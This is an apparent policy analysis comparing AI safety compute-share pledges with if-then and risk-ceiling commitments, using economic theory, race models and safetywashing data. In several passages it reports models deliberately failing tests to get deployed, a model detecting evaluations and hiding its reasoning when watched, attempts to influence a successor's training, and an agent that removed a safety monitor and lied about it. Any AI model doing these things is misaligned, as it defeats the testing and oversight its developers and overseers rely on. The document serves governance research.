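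A company with a better way to reduce risk could get below the ceiling without slowing down. It might use a less efficient kind of model whose reasoning people can read, or withdraw a model that its staff had caught trying to influence the training of the next one. But a monthly ceiling gives companies much less reason to do alignment research that takes years to pay off, because the benefit would not show up in next month's estimate.

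Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate each company's risk for a coming period, and the government would take a weighted average. If three equally weighted assessors put a lab's risk at 0.4, 0.8 and 2.4 percent, the average is 1.2 percent and the lab has to change something. Without the highest estimate, the average is 0.6 percent and the lab can carry on. A month without a takeover would not show which assessor was right, since all three would expect that outcome. The AI Futures Project worries that companies would press the assessors for lower numbers. It also notes that an existing risk report by METR contains no quantitative estimates, so assessors would have to start producing them.

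### Judging whether a model meets the standard

Under all of these rules, somebody has to decide whether a developer has met the standard, and the tests are better at confirming a dangerous ability than at ruling one out. Astra proved that it could break out of a hardened browser by doing so, but a model that fails the same test might succeed with better tools or more attempts. OpenAI therefore treats the result of any single round of testing as a lower bound on the model's abilities.

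A model might also fail tests on purpose. Rodriguez reports that researchers have caught models deliberately doing badly when the models worked out that a good result would prevent their deployment. Under its framework, OpenAI is supposed to either use tests that overcome this or err on the high side when estimating what the model can do.

Testing whether a model will behave well when nobody is watching is harder still. OpenAI gave its models very hard hacking tasks and left tempting targets in the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get into them in 56 percent of the tests, and Astra in none. But according to Rodriguez, testers found that about half the time Astra could detect that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that somebody was reading that reasoning.

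If a model can recognize when it is being tested, the effect on the results depends on which tests it recognizes. If it misbehaves in none of 200 tests, we can be 95 percent confident that its true rate of misbehaviour in such situations is below about 1.5 percent. If it recognized a random half of the tests, only the other 100 count, and the limit rises to about 3 percent, which is still informative. If it recognized exactly those tests in which it would otherwise have misbehaved, the clean result is almost no evidence of how often it misbehaves. According to The Vanguard USA, OpenAI disclosed in October that an Astra agent in real use had removed a safety monitor from code and lied about it.

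Rodriguez writes that the testers told OpenAI they could not determine whether Astra was safe, and that OpenAI released it anyway. OpenAI's framework allows this because the Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations and the company's leaders decide. An independent regulator that treated a model as unsafe until its developer proved otherwise would have had to block the release on the same evidence. Under a risk ceiling, the testers would have had to express their uncertainty as a percentage.

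## Spending pledges and outcome commitments compared

A developer's promise about safety can fail in five ways. It may be too vague to apply. Outsiders may be unable to detect a breach, or the developer may face no consequences for one. The developer may drop the promise when a rival gets ahead. And a developer may do exactly what it promised without making anything safer. The table checks the main cases, including two spending rules from outside AI and two proposals that no government has tried, for each of these failures.

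| Promise or rule | Precise? | Can outsiders see a breach? | Does a breach cost anything? | Does it survive a rival's advance? | Does keeping it reduce risk, or serve its purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 20 percent of compute | A number, but no schedule | No, the evidence came from insiders | Bad press and a letter from senators | Doubtful, since other teams' needs came first | Unknown |
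| India's 2 percent of profit | Yes | Yes | Very little until 2021 | Yes, it binds every large company | Spending rose, results unmeasured |
| US insurers' 80 percent of premiums | Yes | Yes | Automatic refunds | Yes, it binds every insurer | Partly, since claims grew and premiums did not fall lastingly |
| Proposed legal compute floors | The shares are, the exceptions are not | Yes, with auditors inside | Whatever the law sets | At home yes, abroad no | Some delay in forecasts, effect of the research unknown |
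| Anthropic's pledge to pause | Partly | Partly, and its withdrawal was public | Reputation only | No, Anthropic dropped it | Never used |
| OpenAI's Critical rule | The threshold is, the safeguards are not | Partly | Reputation only | Includes an exception for careless rivals, unused for Astra | Led to tighter security for Astra |
| Proposed monthly risk ceiling | The number is, the estimates are not | Only through assessors | Whatever the law sets | At home yes, abroad no | Yes, if the estimates are right |

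None of these passes every test. The insurance rule does best on the first four, but insurers met it largely by letting medical bills grow. Spending rules are generally easier to enforce but also easier to satisfy without achieving much. On the tests of cost and rivals, whether a promise is legally binding matters more than whether it concerns spending or results.

Both kinds of promise tend to be precise in one part and vague in another. A spending pledge combines an exact percentage with a vague definition of safety. An if-then commitment can have a clear trigger, such as OpenAI's description of a Critical cyber model, but leave the required safeguards unspecified. Sometimes the trigger is vague too. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one framework a score of 25 percent for its account of how a model might gain ability after testing, for example through better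 tools. The framework relies on a "safety buffer", apparently a margin for such gains, but gives little detail on how the developer ensures it is wide enough.

Outsiders can check how chips are used more easily than they can check the state of a model. Gan cites research showing that cloud providers can tell whether a customer's chips are training a model or running one. That helps verify a limit on training or a minimum for serving customers. It doesn't show whether a developer has met a safety share, because both safety and capability experiments can involve training. With an outcome commitment, the hardest breach to detect is a test that the developer ran badly or never ran.

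### What a rival's advance does

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan models three labs that race for commercial leadership. Each lab gains from arriving early but bears only part of the danger its speed creates. The labs put 50 percent of their compute into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. (Both figures are starting assumptions. Gan set the strength of the competition to produce the 50 percent.)

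If one lab cuts its capability research to 5 percent, the other two cut theirs only to 44 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 65 percent. If a rule makes all three labs cut to 5 percent, the chance of catastrophe falls to 40 percent. One lab acting alone therefore achieves a little over a quarter of the reduction in risk that a common rule would.

A safety share that binds every lab helps less than one might expect, because it makes speed less dangerous and the labs race harder. When Gan raises the share from 5 to 25 percent, the labs raise capability research from 50 to 75 percent and stop serving customers altogether. The chance of catastrophe falls to 53.6 percent, but by the model's equations it would have fallen to about 46 percent if capability research had stayed at 50 percent, so the faster race cancels roughly a quarter of the benefit. The model surely exaggerates how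 readily labs would abandon their customers, since they earn nothing from them during the race. Even so, the result is a good reason to combine a safety floor with some limit on capability research, as the August 2026 proposal did.

Another difficulty with promises to slow down is that they often depend on having a lead. Amodei has written that the lead of US companies over authoritarian states limits how much democracies can slow down. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how large a lead over China would be enough. Nobody had a clear answer, and American policy seemed to imply that a larger lead was always better. A promise to slow down once the lead is comfortable may therefore never take effect. A flat safety share at least applies regardless of the lead, for as long as the company or the law keeps it in place.

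### Measured and unmeasured work

A theory from labour economics explains why a developer can keep either kind of promise and still achieve little. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied jobs with several parts, only some of which an employer can measure. Their example is paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics of such pay expect teachers, whose time is limited, to put more effort into the basic skills on the test and less into curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. In 1989, a teacher in South Carolina even gave her students the test answers.

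In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the employer chooses how strongly pay depends on each measurement. The best contract maximizes

benefit of the work − cost of the effort − ½ × r × variance of pay,

where r is the worker's dislike of risk. A noisy measurement makes pay less predictable, which is the usual reason to keep incentives weak. Holmstrom and Milgrom add another reason. When tasks compete for the same attention, a reward for the one that is easy to measure takes effort away from the others. If the others matter enough, a fixed wage with no reward at all can be best.

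Suppose a safety team has 20 units of compute and needs both evaluations, which an auditor can count, and new ideas, which nobody can. Let its progress be

√(compute for evaluations × compute for new ideas).

Left to its own judgment, the team might split the compute evenly and reach a progress score of 10. If its managers want a long list of evaluations to show the auditor, and the team spends 18 units of compute on them, the score falls to 6. The lab still spends the same share on safety, and the longer list of evaluations makes its record look better.

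A lab can meet a pledge to devote 20 percent of its computing power to safety by using enough chip-hours, and nobody measures the quality of the research. An if-then rule, which requires a lab to act when a test result crosses a set threshold, covers only the dangers that someone has written a test for. OpenAI's framework, for example, had a threshold for hacking by GPT-6.1 Astra but none for the model's unauthorized behaviour.

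A commitment device needs a penalty larger than the temptation to break the commitment, but a heavy penalty tied to a poor measure pushes a developer harder toward whatever is measured. Penalties make more sense for violations that auditors can establish reliably, such as false records or a training run during a required pause. Scores for research quality should carry little or no penalty.

An employer can also encourage a task by restricting what competes with it. Holmstrom and Milgrom predict the strictest limits on outside activities where the main job is hardest to measure. A firm can let a salesperson on commission run personal errands during working hours, because the commission still gives them a reason to sell, but it has to be stricter with a bureaucrat on a fixed salary. Safety research is more like the bureaucrat's job, and Dean and Larsen's proposed ceiling on capability research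 applies the same logic by limiting the work that competes with safety.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also find that employers should put easily measured tasks in one person's job and the rest in another's. A lab could have one team run evaluations and monitoring against strict targets, which would suit an outcome commitment. A separate team could do long-range research with protected chips and no numerical targets, which would suit a spending pledge.

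### Means, management or results

In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) ask what governments should regulate when they cannot easily observe what they care about. A regulator can prescribe means, such as a particular filter on a factory chimney, or results, such as a limit on the smoke that comes out. It can also regulate management, by requiring each company to identify its own hazards and to write and follow a plan to control them.

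A regulator can prescribe results effectively if it can measure them, or methods if companies are alike and it knows which methods work. Regulating management fits best when results are hard to measure and companies differ too much for one method to suit them all. Coglianese and Lazer draw on cases from food safety, industrial safety and environmental protection. In food safety, for example, processors have to work out where contamination could enter production and set limits at those points.

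A safety share is a loose way to regulate means, since it sets how much a developer spends but not on what. The chimney rule works because engineers know what the filter does, whereas nobody knows what a fifth of a lab's compute does for safety. A monthly ceiling on risk regulates results, which nobody can yet measure reliably. The remaining option is to regulate management. Much of what developers call outcome commitments falls into this category, because the developer chooses the thresholds, runs the tests and judges whether its safeguards are good enough. Safety cases and the controls in the September 2026 accord are also mostly about management.

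Management rules give companies a lot of discretion. In an earlier version of their paper, Coglianese and Lazer (2001) describe such rules as moving policy discretion from the regulator to the company. OpenAI used this kind of discretion when it judged that Astra's safeguards were sufficient. The 2003 version of the paper adds that "good management" is ambiguous and that regulators have to intervene at several stages of production. For AI, that would probably mean reviewing the plan before training, the records during it and the finished model afterwards.

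### The case for a spending share

Even if nobody can measure the results of safety research well, an auditor can count the resources that go into it. The AI Futures Project argues that a fixed number also leaves officials less room for favouritism. A fixed share lets a lab plan too, because researchers deciding whether to spend several years on a difficult problem need to know that they will still have the chips.

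*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) gives an economic reason to protect exploratory research in particular. Much safety research makes small improvements to established techniques. Exploratory research, by contrast, has large upfront costs, and many of its benefits go to people who did not pay for it, which is the standard argument for public research grants. The paper concludes that companies probably do too little exploratory research. It suggests that compulsory insurance could help, because insurers would have their own reasons to fund the research and could concentrate it, perhaps in a single body.

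An outcome commitment does little to support safety research on AI systems that are several generations away. It requires a lab to have safeguards for the threshold its next model might cross, and the lab can meet that requirement without studying later systems. Reserved funding, by contrast, built a lasting research field around the Human Genome Project.

### Safetywashing

A lab can meet a required safety share by relabelling other research as safety work, and some tests intended to measure safety would make this easier. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) named their paper *Safetywashing* after the practice of presenting capability gains as safety progress. They combined the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability tests into one capability score per model, which captured about 71 percent of the variation. They then checked whether various safety tests ranked the models in the same order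 as this score. A correlation of 100 percent means the same order, 0 means no relation and −100 percent means the reverse order.

| What the test is meant to assess | Test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Methods for supervising AI on work that people cannot easily check | QuALITY | 88.8% |
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
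| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Avoiding bias when a question is ambiguous | BBQ Ambiguous | −37.3% |
| Avoiding harmful conduct in text adventure games | MACHIAVELLI | −49.9% |
| Not simply repeating the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −66.8% |

The capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another, so the top four safety tests tracked capability at least as closely as ordinary capability tests did. A lab could train a bigger model that scores higher on ethics and truthfulness tests, and report the training as safety research. The bigger model would probably also be more prone to telling users what they want to hear.

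Whether a safety score tracks capability can depend on its formula. Ren and colleagues used two standard measures of whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Across language models, one measure had a 20 percent correlation with accuracy and the other had a 96 percent correlation. An auditor who accepted the lab's choice of measure could easily approve the wrong project.

A high correlation means that the score would probably have risen anyway. The test can still have value, since a model that gives fewer false answers may well be safer. The finding is also old for this field, as the models date from 2024 or earlier. Most of the tests put questions to a chatbot, whereas current systems act on their own for hours.

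Later work repeats the warning but is less pessimistic. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) again cautions that people easily confuse better performance with better safety, and *Frontier Lag* (2026) adapts the method of Ren and colleagues to audit claims about capability. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of failures in AI agents, finds that capability and safety are only partly correlated, and that training aimed at safe behaviour made agents much less vulnerable than general scaling alone would have. Auditors could therefore ask whether each large project in a safety share improves something that a bigger model would not improve by itself.

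Outcome commitments can have the same problem. A lab that promised not to release a model until it scored 90 percent on TruthfulQA could keep its promise by doing more capability research.

### What a share leaves undone

Even genuine safety research can make models more capable, and in Gan's model this spillover causes most of the loss from setting a share before anyone knows how the research works. Learning in advance whether spillover exists would remove the worst loss, but learning whether safety research is unproductive would not reduce it. So if auditors can study only one thing about a safety share, spillover may be the best choice.

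A fixed share can also force a lab to spend money before it has good safety projects. The law behind the Human Genome Project's ethics programme made an exception for this situation, but the insurance rule gives insurers no credit for keeping claims low.

A lab that has spent its 20 percent may go on training a model it has just found to be dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that much safety research loses its value under those conditions. The paper distinguishes the capabilities developers know how to handle safely from those they have reached. Many safety researchers work on detecting when a model is about to leave the safe range, and such a warning is much less useful if nobody can hold the model back. Racing also gives researchers less time to use the models at each level for safety research, half as much if development goes twice as fast.

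### Early months and late months

Spending a constant share on safety may slow companies at the wrong time, even if they all comply. The AI Futures Project argues that most of the delay would come while AI capabilities are still low. The group would rather have the delay later, when a mistake is more dangerous and better AI systems can help with alignment and governance.

Gan models how large the effect could be. At full speed, the first half of the capability gain takes 15 months and the second half takes 3. Gan assumes that three quarters of the danger falls in those last 3 months. The table applies Gan's equations to two ways of cutting capability research.

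| Effective share for capability research | Months for the first half of the gain | Months for the second half | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% throughout | 15 | 3 | 18 |
| 10% throughout | 24 | 4 | 28 |
| 50% until halfway, then 10% | 15 | 6 | 21 |

The constant cut adds 10 months in total but less than one month to the dangerous half. By the time the slowed lab reaches the halfway point, it has had nine extra months to buy chips and has about three times as many as it would have had there at full speed. Waiting until halfway to make the cut delays the end by only 3 months, yet gives researchers more time with the dangerous models.

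A good risk-based rule would produce a result closer to the last row, because it gets stricter as the danger grows. It could also lead a company to withdraw a single misbehaving model, which a requirement to spend a percentage of compute on safety cannot do.

The best schedules in Gan's work cut capability research early. When customers have already given up about a third of their service, the best schedule Gan finds cuts capability research most at the very start and soon restores it. An early delay gives safety knowledge longer to build up before every later model, while the models in use are still relatively safe. Gan assumes that better models don't speed up safety research, whereas the AI Futures Project expects them to help a great deal. If the AI Futures Project is right, a month of delay is worth much more late than early. If safety research depends mostly on human insight and slow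 experiments, an early month may be worth just as much.

The AI Futures Project prefers risk-based rules but acknowledges that assessors could come under pressure and that long-term research could be neglected. It also says the rules need competent assessors and a government that takes them seriously.

Risk estimates for a single company can also miss harms that occur elsewhere. If a lab's models can be copied, keeping them less capable for longer limits what thieves can steal, so early delay has some value that a monthly estimate might leave out. The group also worries that badly run risk assessment would displace simpler rules that are harder to game.

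### One lab and three events

Imagine a lab with 100 units of compute that uses 40 for capability research, 40 to serve customers and 20 for safety research. Under a spending pledge, it must use at least 20 percent of its compute for safety every quarter. Under an if-then rule, it must stop training any model that can break into well-protected networks unaided until outside reviewers accept the lab's safeguards. Assume that auditors check both promises and that the penalties exceed any gain from cheating. Each event below starts from the same allocation.

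A rival takes the lead, and the lab wants 15 more units for capability research. No model has crossed the threshold, so under the if-then rule alone the lab can take them from safety, which drops from 20 units to 5. The spending pledge keeps safety at 20 units, but the lab can take the 15 units from serving customers instead. Its capability research rises to 55 units either way.

Suppose safety projects using 12 of the 20 units stop producing anything useful. The if-then rule lets the lab move those units wherever it likes. The spending pledge requires it to keep using them for safety, so it may repeat old evaluations or choose work that also improves its products. A lab that has made both promises has the same problem. A better-designed pledge would let the lab donate the compute to outside researchers or save it for a later quarter.

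Finally, a test shows that a model in training can break into protected networks. The training run is using 30 units. The spending pledge alone would allow the lab to continue, since it is still using 20 percent for safety, but the if-then rule requires it to stop.

| Event | 20 percent share | If-then rule | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rival takes the lead | Binds and protects safety research | Does not bind | The share binds |
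| Safety projects stop producing | Binds, possibly wastefully | Does not bind | The share binds, possibly wastefully |
| A test reveals a dangerous capability | Does not bind | Binds and stops the run | The if-then rule binds |

The two promises can also support each other. Suppose the safeguards need 120 unit-months of research, and the lab moves the 30 units from the stopped run to that work. Together with the protected 20 units, it has 50 and can finish in 2.4 months. If it had earlier cut safety to 5 units to chase its rival, it would have 35 and need 3.4 months. The difference in chips is modest because a stopped lab has a strong incentive to put its spare compute into restarting. It can't as easily find people who already understand the problem, whom the protected share would have funded in earlier years.

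Without auditors and penalties, the if-then rule could also fail. A lab that is behind its competitors when it gets a bad test result can rewrite the rule, much as Anthropic rewrote its pledge to pause.

### Who prefers which design

Bengio and colleagues asked for both a spending share and outcome commitments in 2024, and their paper contains a good reason to combine them. Because tests cannot reliably rule out a dangerous ability, any rule that depends on staying below a threshold needs a large safety margin. Better tests would allow a smaller margin, so research funded by a spending share could make an outcome commitment easier to keep.

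The AI Futures Project would use compute shares until governments can run a competent system of risk assessment.

Amodei prefers conditions that developers must meet. Mowshowitz attributes to him the view that moderate caution and excellent day-to-day work can reduce the risks of AI to an acceptable level. Someone who believes this has more reason to examine how well a developer works than how much it spends. Amodei presents his five principles for legislation as a minimum and opposes a federal law that would broadly override the states.

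Fist and colleagues want any rule to impose little burden if automated AI research turns out to be harmless, and to avoid systematically disadvantaging careful labs. A permanent 25 percent share would be hard to reconcile with the first aim. A rule that shifts resources to safety only after a threshold is crossed fits that aim better, since companies would give up little unless the danger appeared.

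The Effective Altruism Forum post *how should you slow down ai progress if it becomes necessary* recommends several layers of restriction, beginning with a hard cap on research compute. ChinaTalk compares limiting the resources companies put into research with making them wait longer to release new models. Longer waits would probably preserve the American lead over China, because Chinese developers would have fewer new models to learn from, but would not slow research inside the American companies. ChinaTalk notes that governments could do both.

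A combined rule also has to specify how the chips will be used when a dangerous project stops. OpenAI found other uses for most of Astra's chips within a week. An if-then rule that only halts a training run lets the company decide how to reuse the chips. A fixed safety share protects the compute already set aside for safety but does not require the company to add any of the freed chips to it.
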